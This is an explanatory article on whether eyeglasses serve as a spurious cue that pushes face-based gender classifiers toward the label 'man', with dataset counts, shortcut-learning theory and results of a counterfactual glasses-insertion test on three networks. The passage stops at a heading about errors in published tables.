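# Eyeglasses as a Spurious Cue in Gender Classification, and the Fairness of Face-Attribute Models

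## What gender classifiers do and how glasses came under suspicion

A face-attribute classifier is a model that takes a photograph of a face and outputs a label, such as the person's gender, their age group, or whether they are smiling or wearing glasses. Companies sell gender classification as part of larger face-analysis products, and social scientists use it to count men and women in image collections too large to sort by hand. In *How does a computer ‘see’ gender?*, Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, describes using it to measure how often men and women appear in online image searches. These systems usually offer only two genders, as did all four that Owens, Freiburger and colleagues (2024) tested in *Face the Facts* (Amazon Rekognition, Deepface, Face++ and Kairos).

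Some widely used sets of training photos show more men than women in glasses. A classifier trained on them can learn to treat glasses as evidence that a face is a man's, which makes it more likely to label a woman "man" when she wears glasses. The idea is plausible, but people often repeat it more confidently than its history warrants. It began as a guess near the end of a paper about robots, and most of the evidence for it now comes from one controlled experiment from 2023.

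### How a classifier learns

Engineers train a gender classifier on photographs of faces labelled "man" or "woman", setting some aside to test it later. The model is typically a neural network, a long series of calculations that turns pixel values into a score, with anywhere from tens of thousands to many millions of adjustable weights. Engineers often start with a network that already recognises common objects and adapt it to faces, which is called transfer learning. Pew's researchers did this for the models they describe in *The challenges of using machine learning to identify gender in images* (2019).

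For a photograph $x$ the network computes a score $f(x)$, and a standard formula squeezes that score into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f(x)}}$$

Let the gender label $y$ be 1 for "man" and 0 for "woman". The usual penalty for one photograph, the cross-entropy loss, is then

$$L = -\left[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

The penalty for a face labeled "man" is about 0.11 when $p = 0.9$ and about 2.30 when $p = 0.1$, so confident mistakes get large penalties. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the average penalty across the training photographs.

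The formula has no term for where in the picture the useful information is, so any feature that lowers the average is equally acceptable, whether it is a jawline, a haircut or a pair of frames. The average also gives every photograph the same weight, so a kind of face that appears in one photograph in a hundred supplies only about a hundredth of the terms, however badly the model does on it.

Engineers then run the finished model on the photographs they held back and report the share it gets right. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) split its photographs by person, using those of 8,000 people to train the networks, those of another 1,000 to fit the final classifiers, and those of the last 1,000 to test the model. Since nobody in the test had appeared in training, the model could not score well by recognising people. The model was right 98% of the time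 for gender and 99% for glasses.

That is a careful split, but all the photographs still came from one collection of celebrity pictures. In its review of earlier work on estimating age from faces, *Deep expectation of real and apparent age from a single image* (Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool, 2016) states the assumption behind such tests, that the training and test data have the same distribution and were captured under the same conditions.

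Pew Research Center's experiment gives a rough idea of what happens when the assumption fails. Pew gathered seven collections of face photographs and trained models on each collection alone and on a mixture of all seven, keeping the size of the training set and the balance of men and women constant. It then tested every model on unseen photographs from all seven sources. The mixed model got 87% right, and the single-source models between 74% and 82%. The gap between the mixed and single-source models matters more than the absolute figures, which are a poor guide to commercial products because Pew used fairly few training images.

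Overall accuracy can also hide a difference in accuracy between men and women. Pew gives the example of a model that is 76% accurate overall but labels 93% of men correctly and only 60% of women. Six of Pew's eight models were more accurate on men, even though all eight had been trained on equal numbers of men and women.

### What the gender label records

Accuracy in all these tests means agreement with the gender label, so an auditor has to know where the label came from. Most of the evidence on glasses comes from two kinds of photo collection, and in both, the labels were assigned without asking the people pictured.

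The first is CelebA, which Liu and colleagues built for the work above. It holds 202,599 photographs of about ten thousand celebrities, each with 40 yes/no labels. These include "Male" and "Eyeglasses", so CelebA is an obvious place to study the two together. Liu and colleagues say only that "a professional labeling company" assigned the labels. Park and He (2026) note in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* that this leaves unknown who the annotators were, how they settled ambiguous faces, and how consistently they worked. They therefore treat "Male" as a record of how a face looked to a stranger, and draw no conclusion from it about biological sex or the person's own identity. Because the label has only two values, "no" has to stand for "woman". Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern in a footnote to *Attention IoU*, but use the label because existing research on bias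 in CelebA does.

As records of appearance, though, these two labels are among the steadiest in the collection. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people label 1,000 CelebA images independently. They disagreed about "Male" on 23 images and about "Eyeglasses" on 3, and in all three of those the glasses sat on top of the person's head. (On "Pointy Nose" they disagreed 490 times, which is close to tossing a coin.) Wu and colleagues then checked CelebA's own labels against a consensus of two annotators:

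| CelebA label | Wrong when the label is "yes" | Wrong when the label is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 4.2% | 0.18% |
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.43% |

Errors of this size are unlikely to create a large gender gap in glasses by themselves. However, the error rate does not show whether the "Male" label matches a person's actual gender, because two strangers can agree on someone's gender from a photo and both be wrong.

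The second kind of collection takes its pictures and gender labels from profiles on IMDB, the online film database. For *IMDB-WIKI*, Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool took the site's list of the 100,000 most popular actors and had a program copy the name, date of birth, gender and pictures from each profile. This yielded 460,723 face images of 20,284 celebrities, along with a smaller set from Wikipedia. They wanted the pictures for age estimation, but the dataset also includes gender, coded 0 for female, 1 for male and blank where unknown.

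The label here belongs to a profile, and it is applied to a photograph only on the assumption that a picture with one face shows the profile's owner. Many of the images are film stills, in which the glasses may be part of a costume. The data file doesn't record glasses, so anyone who wants to know how many men and women wear them has to label the images first.

Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023) ran the controlled glasses experiment in *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* on a smaller collection of 58,658 cropped faces. Most of these faces also came from IMDB, and the collection was split about evenly between men and women.

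### Spurious cues and shortcuts

Even if we set aside the objection that nobody should assign gender from a photograph, we still have to decide which features a classifier ought to rely on. A spurious cue is a feature that goes with the label in the training photographs but is not what the label should record. Serianni and colleagues define spurious correlation similarly, as a link between an attribute and a target that have no causal relation. Glasses fit this description because putting them on doesn't change anyone's gender. The share of men among wearers can also easily differ between a film archive and a company's badge photographs.

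A shortcut is a decision rule, learned in training, that relies on a spurious cue. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) did much to popularize the term, using it for rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real-world use. Classifying a face as male because it has glasses would be a shortcut. A network combines many pieces of evidence, so glasses may change its prediction only when the other evidence is nearly balanced.

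An auditor needs separate evidence that glasses are associated with gender in the photographs and that the model uses them as a shortcut. A model trained on a collection full of men in glasses can still rely on jaws and hair. Counting the glasses shows only that the model could have learned the shortcut, so the auditor has to test the model to establish whether it did.

The ordinary test on held-back photographs is a poor way to detect whether a classifier relies on glasses. If men wear most of the glasses in the training photographs, they also wear most of them in a test set from the same source, so a rule that treats glasses as a sign of a man will mostly produce correct answers. The rule fails women with glasses and, to a lesser degree, men without them, but women with glasses are rare in both sets.

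### How the suspicion arose

Glasses were known to cause problems in face analysis before anyone in this line of work linked them to gender. Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool (2015) listed glasses, dark images and old photographs among the main causes of failure in *DEX*, the age-estimation project for which they collected the IMDB images. They treated glasses as a defect in the picture that makes a face harder to read.

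The link to gender appears in Arriaga, Plöger and Valdenegro (2017), *Real-time Convolutional Neural Networks for Emotion and Gender Classification*. The researchers wanted robots to recognise gender and emotion in real time, but the leading networks were too large for a robot's computer. They designed two small ones, with roughly 600,000 and 60,000 weights. For gender they used the 460,723 IMDB images, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The two networks reached 96% and 95% accuracy, with no sign in those figures of a problem with glasses.

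Their firmer observation about glasses came from emotion classification. They had trained the same designs on FER-2013, a set of 35,887 greyscale faces sorted into seven emotions, and got 66% right. They then used guided back-propagation, a technique that marks the pixels with the most influence on an output. The marked regions included frowns, teeth, eyebrows and widened eyes. This suggested why the network kept classing people with glasses as "angry". The "angry" output responds strongly to a frown, and dark frames look rather like one.

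The remark about gender comes afterwards, under "Future work", and is much more tentative. They reported that their gender networks were biased towards western facial features and accessories, and attributed this to training data that consisted mostly of western actors, writers and cinematographers. They added that glasses "can also interfere with the gender classification", and guessed that this was because most of the training images of people with glasses were labelled "man". They gave no count to support this and did not test the same faces with and without glasses. The conference version, Arriaga, Valdenegro-Toro and Plöger (2019), repeats both remarks almost word for word but adds neither a count nor such a test. Its pixel visualisations show only the emotion networks.

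An auditor should treat the two remarks separately because the errors they describe have different causes. The emotion error occurs because frames resemble features of an angry face, and it could occur even if angry people in the training photographs wore glasses no more often than anyone else. The gender error, if the guess is right, comes from the proportions of the training data, not from what frames look like. A finding that dark frames lead a classifier to answer "angry" is therefore no evidence that they lead one to answer "man".

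The guess is also imprecise. Most people with glasses could be labeled "man" simply because most people in the collection are. Suppose a collection has 700 photographs of men and 300 of women, and one in ten of each wears glasses. Seventy of the hundred wearers are men, the same 70% as in the whole collection, so glasses alone don't help a classifier predict gender. They would be evidence for "man" only if men wore them at a higher rate than women. Arriaga and colleagues may well have meant this, but they did not write it or measure it.

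Pew's 2019 essay brought the example to a general readership. To explain how unrepresentative photographs can mislead a model, it describes a hypothetical set of training images "in which every man is wearing glasses", from which a model might learn to treat glasses as a strong sign of a man. The essay uses this example to show that poor training examples can be hard to spot in advance. It reports no count of glasses in Pew's seven collections and no test of how glasses affect Pew's models, so it is not evidence that real gender classifiers rely on glasses.

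## How glasses become evidence for the label "man"

An audit for the glasses shortcut begins by comparing how often men and women wear glasses in the training photographs.

### Counting the glasses

The team behind the controlled glasses experiment works at Gdańsk University of Technology. In the journal version of their study, Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2025), in *Targeted Data Augmentation for Improving Model Robustness*, give these counts for the 47,009 photographs they used for training:

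| Gender label | With glasses | Without glasses | Total | Share with glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 2,659 | 21,107 | 23,766 | 11.19% |
| Woman | 334 | 22,909 | 23,243 | 1.44% |

They summarise the imbalance with the class ratio, which is the share of one class's photographs that contain an item, divided by the share in the other class:

$$\frac{2659/23766}{334/23243} \approx 7.79$$

A ratio of 1 would mean that men and women wore glasses equally often. The same paper also examines photographs of skin lesions, where dark frames around the picture appear in 26% of malignant cases and 5% of benign ones, a ratio of 5.01. Glasses have the higher ratio, but the dark frames are much more common, and they correlate more strongly with the diagnosis (0.29) than glasses do with gender (0.20). Readers therefore need the raw shares as well as the class ratio, which does not show how common the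 item is.

Two other collections have a similar imbalance. In CelebA, women are 21% of the faces with eyeglasses, according to a table in *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019), but 58% of the training photographs, according to counts in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). Together these figures imply that eyeglasses are about 5 times as common on men as on women. *A Replication Study* (2019), which used photographs from dating profiles rather than of celebrities, reports eyewear on 20% of straight men and 4% of straight women, also a ratio of 5.

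### What the detector's mistakes do to the ratio

The Gdańsk team trained a network to detect glasses and used it to label all 47,009 faces. Its training data were a small subsample that the team had labelled by hand and a public set of computer-generated faces with and without glasses. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged faces that really have glasses with the share of faces with glasses that it flags, was about 0.96. The paper does not give separate scores for men and women.

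Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the standard correction. Let $\pi^*$ be the share that the detector flags, $s$ the share of real glasses it finds, and $f$ the share of bare faces it flags by mistake. The true share is then

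$$\pi = \frac{\pi^* - f}{s - f}$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for men and women, the denominators cancel and the true class ratio is $(0.1119 - f)/(0.0144 - f)$. Missed glasses then don't affect this ratio, since the detector misses the same proportion in both groups, but false alarms make the measured ratio too low. With a false-alarm rate of half a percent, the true ratio would be about 11, and with one percent, it would be about 23. This fits the general rule in the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* that errors equally likely in both groups usually shrink the difference between them.

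The detector flagged only 1.44% of women as wearing glasses, so its false-alarm rate among women can't be much higher than that. A detector that wrongly flagged 4% of faces without glasses would have flagged about 930 women even if none wore glasses, but this one flagged 334.

The ratio could be too high only if the detector treated men and women differently. It might miss the thin or rimless frames that some women wear, or mistake men's heavy brows for frames. These errors would have to be large to remove the imbalance. For the true ratio to be half the measured one, a detector that found 96% of men's glasses would have to find only 48% of women's. For false alarms alone to explain the whole gap, about 2,300 of the 2,659 flagged men would have to be wearing no glasses. Either error rate is hard to reconcile with an F1 of 0.96, but a smaller distortion is quite possible.

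An auditor can settle most of this in an afternoon by looking at all 334 flagged women, a sample of the flagged men, and a sample of the unflagged women. The last sample needs to be the largest because even a low miss rate among the 22,909 unflagged women would add many wearers. If 300 random photographs from that group contained no glasses, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (the usual 95% limit), and the ratio could be as low as 4.6. If 1,000 photographs contained none, that lower limit would rise to about 6.5.

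### How much a pair of glasses is worth

A classifier has to reason in the opposite direction, from glasses to gender. Of the 2,993 faces with glasses, 2,659 belong to men, which is 89%. Of the 44,016 faces without glasses, 48% belong to men. The correlation coefficient for the table is

$$\phi = \frac{2659 \times 22909 - 334 \times 21107}{\sqrt{2993 \times 44016 \times 23766 \times 23243}} \approx 0.20$$

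which most people would call weak. As a rule on its own, "man if glasses, woman if not" gets 54.4% of the photographs right, when answering "man" every time would get 50.6%.

Glasses are strong evidence on the faces that have them but poor evidence across the collection, because only 6% of the faces have glasses and the rule is barely better than a coin toss for the other 94%. A model with no information about a face has an average cross-entropy penalty of about 0.693. Information about glasses alone would lower that average to 0.671 over all photographs, a drop of 3%, and to 0.350 over the faces with glasses, a drop of about half. An auditor who screens possible cues by their correlation with the label could easily discard glasses.

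Real classifiers see the rest of the face too, and Bayes' rule shows how the two kinds of evidence combine. Write $r$ for everything in the photograph except the glasses. Assume that among men, and separately among women, whether someone wears glasses is unrelated to the rest of their appearance. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{man}\mid \text{glasses}, r)}{P(\text{woman}\mid \text{glasses}, r)} = \frac{P(\text{man}\mid r)}{P(\text{woman}\mid r)} \times \frac{P(\text{glasses}\mid\text{man})}{P(\text{glasses}\mid\text{woman})}$$

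The last fraction is the class ratio, so a pair of glasses multiplies the odds of "man" by 7.8. A bare face multiplies them by 0.90, which hardly matters. The effect of glasses depends on how sure the rest of the face has already made the classifier:

| Odds for "woman" from the rest of the face | Probability of "woman" before glasses | Probability of "woman" with glasses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 20% |
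| 5 to 1 | 83% | 39% |
| 20 to 1 | 95% | 72% |
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 93% |

Glasses change the predicted label only when the rest of the face favours "woman" by less than 7.8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. A classifier can therefore give glasses exactly the weight the training data justify and still label most women in glasses correctly. The errors will be among women whose faces would be ambiguous to classify even without the glasses.

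The independence assumption is the weak point in this calculation. Park and He found that the appearance labels in CelebA form groups, and that one group includes facial hair, signs of age, heavier build, neckties and the label "Male". Glasses may well go with age too, in which case grey hair already provides some of the evidence about gender that glasses seem to add. Suppose 30% of older men and 10% of older women in a collection wore glasses. The right multiplier for an older face would then be 3, whatever the ratio for the whole collection. For other kinds of face it could be higher than 7.8. The figures in the table are therefore a rough guide to the size of the effect.

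### Why training keeps the cue

Training adjusts a model to lower its average penalty, so it tends to keep a cue that raises the penalty on a few photographs and lowers it on many more. For example, a model might have no information about the 2,993 faces with glasses except the glasses. If it ignores them and gives each face a 50% probability of being a man, the penalty is 0.69 per face, or about 2,075 in total. If it raises that probability to 89%, the penalty falls to 0.12 for each man and rises to 2.19 for each woman, more than three times what it was. Because only 334 of the faces are women, the total still falls to about 1,047.

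Differentiating the penalty shows how training gets there. For one photograph,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f} = p - y$$

so each photograph pushes the score towards its own label, by an amount equal to the model's current error on it. At first the men in glasses far outweigh the women, and the weight on glasses grows. It stops growing when the two sides balance. In the glasses-only model that happens at 89%, where 2,659 men each push with a force of 0.112 and 334 women each push back with 0.888, and both sides come to about 297. The women in glasses do affect the result, then, but they are too few to bring the weight down to zero.

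This arithmetic assumes that the network can find the glasses, and networks tend to rely more on features that are easy to find. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In one experiment, they made images containing a circle and a square whose colours were both correlated with the label, and varied the relative size of the shapes. A standard image network relied too much on the larger shape, even when it was less predictive. In their simpler experiments, linear models showed little of this bias. A single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it, and extra layers made it worse.

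Glasses seem highly available to a model as a feature, since frames have sharp edges, stretch across most of a cropped face and sit in nearly the same place every time. But *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut was more available when it correlated more strongly with the label, which counts against glasses, whose correlation is 0.20. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020) also cites an observation by Nam and colleagues that a correlated attribute affects a classifier only if it is easier to learn than the target. It is not obvious that glasses are easier to learn than gender, because networks learn gender from faces very well.

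*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which a network adopts a feature once it saves more bits in describing the labels than are needed to describe the rule. On the Gdańsk counts, glasses alone would save about 1,500 bits over the full training set but only about 16 bits over 500 photographs. The saving would be smaller for a model that already used hair and jaws. Collecting more photographs from the same source might therefore strengthen the dependence on glasses, because with enough wearers even a rare cue can save more bits than its rule requires. In their theory, more data can also have the opposite effect, since it helps a network move beyond crude shortcuts to better features.

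#### Gradient starvation

Once a network has learned one feature, it may learn less about the others. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) sets out the theory of this effect, and the formula $p - y$ gives the basic idea. Suppose a man is wearing glasses, and the model estimates from his jaw and hair that he is 60% likely to be a man. The error of 0.4 pushes the model to learn more from his jaw. If the model then learns that glasses multiply the odds by 7.8, its estimate rises to 92% and the error falls to 0.08. His photograph now has only a fifth of its former influence on every other weight in the network, so the model learns less about jaws from it.

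The formal version gives each feature $j$ a strength $s_j$, and writes $z_j^*$ for how strongly the fully trained network responds to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d s_1^2} < 0$$

which means that making feature 1 stronger leaves the trained network less responsive to feature 2. The paper proves that this happens under cross-entropy training when the first feature is the stronger and the two are coupled, so that learning one affects the other. The proof covers two classes, two features and very wide networks that behave almost linearly. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out a gap between the proof and the name, which is that the proof concerns the end of training and does not explicitly show gradients shrinking along the way.

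Under the theorem, a stronger feature starves a weaker one, and glasses are probably among the weaker features over a whole collection. Park and He report a correlation of −0.79 between lipstick and the label "Male" in CelebA. This suggests that makeup and hair are more likely to starve glasses than glasses are to starve the jaw and the hair, and a network might then ignore glasses altogether. The theory does support the narrower claim that, within the small set of men in glasses, glasses can provide much of the evidence for the label, so the network learns less from those photographs about what else makes the faces look male.

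However, *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that once a network has learned a shortcut, the examples that fit it contribute little to further training, and those that contradict it become relatively more influential. The Gdańsk numbers have the same pattern, since at the balance point described above women are 11% of the faces with glasses but supply half of the total force. In a sufficiently capable network, pressure from the contradicting examples can lead to better features. Batch size may matter too. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) concludes that training on the whole dataset at every step favours shortcuts, while training on small random batches favours features that are always correct. The Gdańsk team trained their gender classifiers on batches of two, and glasses still changed some of the predictions. But they trained for only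 five passes through the data, and the theory concerns where training eventually settles.

The main reason to expect a classifier to learn to use glasses is that doing so lowers its average error. The cue's availability makes this more likely. Gradient starvation may strengthen the tendency, but nobody has demonstrated it for this cue.

### Whether using glasses is a mistake at all

Someone could reasonably object that the classifier is right to use glasses if they lower its average error. Suppose we take 100 faces with glasses from the training distribution for which everything else favours "woman" by 5 to 1. On the figures above, 61 of them belong to men. A classifier that uses the glasses labels all 100 "man" and makes 39 errors, while one that ignores them labels all 100 "woman" and makes 61. On this view, the first classifier is weighing its evidence properly, and its use of glasses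 reflects a statistical fact that shouldn't be called bias.

The objection is correct about the training distribution. Even the formal definition of a spurious feature concedes it. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits a model's input into a core part and a spurious part, and calls the second part spurious if

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment}$$

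The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". In words, the spurious part adds information about the label during training but not in deployment. The best predictor for the training data will use the spurious part, and will perform worse in deployment as a result.

How much worse depends on who wears glasses where the classifier is used. If a company ran the glasses-only model on its staff, and equal numbers of women and men there wore glasses, the average penalty on the wearers would be 1.16, compared with 0.69 for a model that ignored glasses. For the learned weight to reduce the average penalty, men would have to make up at least 72% of the wearers. A film archive may well meet that condition, but an office or an airport may not.

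It also matters who is misclassified. In the example of 100 faces, using glasses as a cue replaces 61 errors on men with 39 errors on women. There are fewer errors, but all of them are now on women in glasses, who will be misclassified whenever they are photographed wearing them. An average error rate can't show whether this is acceptable, because that depends on what the label is used for and how much harm a wrong one does.

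The objection also assumes that trained networks rely on a cue only as much as the data justify, but several experiments suggest that they rely on it more. Hermann and colleagues define shortcut bias as a model's reliance on a shortcut minus that of an optimal classifier, so justified use doesn't count as bias. They trained networks to predict CelebA's "Attractive" label while varying how reliably smiling went with it. As the link grew stronger, accuracy on faces that broke the pattern fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. Nobody has yet repeated this experiment with glasses and gender.

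*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can use a shortcut even when there is no statistical reason to. The researchers built a dataset in which one feature always gave the right label, another, ten times larger in scale, gave it 90% of the time, and the remaining 298 were noise. A linear model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, but when the researchers reversed the shortcut so that it was usually wrong, accuracy fell below 40%. The model had used the shortcut for the training examples that fitted it and memorised the noise in those that did not.

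They trace this to cross-entropy training, which tends towards the solution that separates the training examples by the widest margin for the smallest weights. A large-scale shortcut plus some memorised noise can do this with smaller weights than the reliable feature. Their proof requires fewer than a tenth of the examples to contradict the shortcut. Glasses do not meet that condition, because women with glasses and men without them together make up 46% of the Gdańsk photographs. Among faces with glasses, women make up 11%, which is close to the limit, but the theorem does not cover a cue that is absent from most of the pictures.

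Their distinction between the two situations is still useful because the objection is stronger for some labels than others. If a stranger assigned the gender label by looking at the photograph, as happened with CelebA, the visible face should almost determine the label, and glasses should add little. A classifier that relies on glasses in that case has learned the task badly. If the label came from an IMDB profile, as it did for most of the Gdańsk faces, a small or blurred picture may leave the label in doubt. Glasses then carry information that the rest of the picture lacks, and using them does reduce errors on that collection.

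Hair-colour classification shows how heavily errors can fall on one group. In CelebA, blond men are under 1% of the training photographs. *Gradient Starvation* reports that an ordinary network trained to tell blond from dark hair was 95% accurate overall but 40% accurate on blond men. Idrissi and colleagues trained the same kind of network in the same ordinary way, but chose among their trained models by accuracy on the worst-served group, and accuracy on that group was 80%. A good part of the first network's errors on blond men evidently came from training choices that could have been different, rather than from following an optimal rule.

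### Three routes to the same error

Suppose a classifier labels a woman correctly without her glasses and calls her "man" when she puts them on. The imbalance in the training photographs is one explanation, but two others would produce the same mistake. A simplified equation for the change in her score separates them:

$$\Delta f = w - e(x) + c(x)$$

A positive change moves the prediction towards "man". Here $w$ is the weight the model gives to glasses themselves, $e(x)$ is the evidence it got from the part of her face that the glasses now cover, and $c(x)$ is the effect of mistaking the frames for something else.

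The first term, the statistical route, shifts everyone's score in the same direction. If men wear most of the glasses in the training data, $w$ is positive, and glasses lower the model's confidence in the correct label for women and raise it for men. Under the independence assumption, a model that gave the Gdańsk imbalance its statistically correct weight would have $w = \ln(7.79/0.90) \approx 2.2$. The effect should disappear if the training photographs have a class ratio of 1, and reverse if women wear most of the glasses.

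The second term is the occlusion effect, which does not depend on the class ratio. Glasses hide part of the eyes and brows, so the model loses the information it was getting from them. If a woman's eyes were helping to mark her as a woman, covering them moves the prediction towards "man", just as covering a man's heavy brows moves it towards "woman".

Occlusion may not affect men and women equally, however. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) found that red or pink lips, cheeks and eyes were enough by themselves to produce the answer "female", while the nose and forehead were enough for "male". Glasses cover the eyes but leave most of the nose and forehead exposed, so they would reduce that classifier's accuracy more for women. Makeup may be part of the reason. *Gender-From-Iris or Gender-From-Mascara?* (Kuehlkamp, Becker and Bowyer, 2017) found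 that gender was much harder to predict from iris images once cosmetics were taken into account, and *Predicting Gender from Iris Texture May Be Harder Than It Seems* (2018) reports a significant fall in accuracy after training on eyes without makeup. Those studies used close-ups of eyes, so they only suggest what happens with whole faces. If the same holds there, occlusion should affect women with eye makeup most, and sunglasses should reduce accuracy more than clear lenses.

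The third term covers confusion of the frames with another feature, much as an emotion classifier can mistake dark frames for an angry frown. For gender, the obvious candidate is eyebrows. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* reports that in CelebA, 72% of faces with bushy eyebrows belong to men and 92% of those with arched eyebrows belong to women. Adjusted for the larger number of women in CelebA, a bushy brow multiplies the odds of "man" by about 3.6, and an arched brow multiplies the odds of "woman" by about 8. If the model mistook a thick, straight frame for a bushy brow, its errors would lean towards "man". If it mistook a thin, curved frame for an arched brow, they would lean towards "woman". Rimless glasses should have little effect. No published experiment has tested this for gender, so it remains a conjecture.

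| Route | Effect on women | Effect on men | What should change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses as statistical evidence | Towards "man" | Further towards "man" | The class ratio in the training photographs |
| Occlusion effect | Mostly towards "man" | Mostly towards "woman" | How much of the eye region the glasses hide |
| Frames mistaken for another feature | Depends on the frames | Depends on the frames | The shape, thickness and colour of the frames |

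All three routes can operate in one model, and each can turn "woman" into "man". When the Gdańsk team added glasses to their test faces, most of the predictions that changed went from "woman" to "man". This fits the statistical route but doesn't rule out the other two. Some predictions also changed from "man" to "woman". A positive weight on glasses cannot produce those changes, so they point to hidden features or misread frames.

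## Testing a classifier by adding glasses to every face

To test whether a classifier relies on glasses, an auditor can add or remove them in a photograph, leave everything else alone, and see whether the predicted label changes. Removing glasses is difficult because the editor has to invent what was behind them. *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch, 2020) therefore proposed adding the suspected item instead, a method now known as counterfactual bias insertion.

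Researchers tried this kind of test on a network that labels photographs of skin lesions benign or malignant. Some of these photographs have a black frame around the edge, and the researchers suspected that the network treated it as a sign of cancer. When they added a frame to 884 benign lesions, the number labelled malignant rose from 31 to 228. The frame rarely covers any of the lesion, so nearly all the medical evidence was still visible. Glasses are a harder case because they cover part of the face, so a changed label can have more than one cause.

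### The procedure

For glasses, the test has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on every test photograph and store its label and score.
2. Paste a pair of glasses at eye level on each photograph.
3. Run the classifier again on the altered copies.
4. Count the labels that changed, note the direction of each change, and compare the classifier's accuracy before and after.

If $c_k$ is the predicted label for photograph $k$ and $c'_k$ is the label after the glasses go on, the flip rate over $n$ photographs is

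$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[c_k \neq c'_k]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a changed label and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't use the gender labels, so errors in them can't affect the flip rate.

For accuracy, the Gdańsk team used the F1 score. Take "woman" as the class of interest. Precision $P$ is the share of faces labelled "woman" by the model that really have that gender label, and recall $R$ is the share of women that the model labels "woman". F1 is their harmonic mean:

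$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of women labelled correctly, $FP$ the number of men labelled "woman", and $FN$ the number of women labelled "man". With two classes of equal size and few errors, F1 is close to accuracy.

An auditor needs both measures. If glasses spoil 100 correct labels and repair 100 wrong ones, F1 hardly moves although 200 labels have changed.

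It also makes sense to leave out people already wearing glasses. The Gdańsk team pasted glasses on every test photograph. If their test set resembles their training set, about 6% of the faces already had glasses, so the flip rate for faces without them is probably a little higher than the reported rate.

### Results for three ordinary networks

Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues ran the test on three networks that they had trained with no correction for glasses. Two of them, DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B2, are convolutional networks, which pass small filters across the image. The third, a Vision Transformer (ViT), cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to all the others. The test set had 11,649 photographs, 5,808 of men and 5,841 of women. The team pasted several pairs of glasses onto the faces, one pair at a time, and averaged the results.

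| Network | Flip rate | Flips from "woman" to "man" | F1 before | F1 after | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 7.80% | 90.02% | 96.90 | 91.98 | 4.93 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 6.88% | 78.76% | 96.41 | 91.81 | 4.60 |
| ViT | 2.25% | 88.55% | 97.69 | 96.48 | 1.21 |

Almost all the DenseNet and ViT flips went from "woman" to "man", which is how the article describes the flips in general, but about one in five EfficientNet flips went from "man" to "woman".

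A flip rate of 7.8% sounds modest, but it is an average over men and women, and the flips fall very unevenly. DenseNet changed its label on about 908 photographs. Ninety percent of these changes, or 818, were from "woman" to "man", which is equivalent to 14% of the women in the test set. The other 91 were equivalent to 1.6% of the men. The article does not print these shares. They are derived from its totals, as are the others in this table:

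| Network | "Woman" to "man" | As a share of women | "Man" to "woman" | As a share of men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 818 | 14.0% | 91 | 1.6% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 631 | 10.8% | 170 | 2.9% |
| ViT | 232 | 4.0% | 30 | 0.5% |

The shares for women are somewhat too high because the team sorted flips by predicted label. The 818 therefore include some men whom DenseNet labelled "woman" at first and "man" once glasses were added.

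The F1 scores allow a rough estimate of how many women lost a correct label. If we treat F1 as accuracy, DenseNet made about 361 errors before the glasses were added and 934 after, an increase of 573. Since 908 labels flipped, about 741 flips must have made a correct label wrong, and about 168 must have corrected a wrong one. At most 91 of the corrections can be flips from "man" to "woman", so at least 77 were men first labelled "woman". Between 650 and 741 women therefore lost a correct label, or 11% to 13% of the women in the test set.

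ViT's lower flip rate could mean either that it relies less on glasses or that it is less affected when something hides the eyes. The result also does not show that transformers resist spurious cues in general. In the same article's skin-lesion experiment, a black frame flipped 67% of ViT's predictions, far more than for either convolutional network.

### Errors in the published tables

The figures for the three untreated networks are the same in the 2023 preprint and the 2025 journal article, but the originals contain three mistakes.

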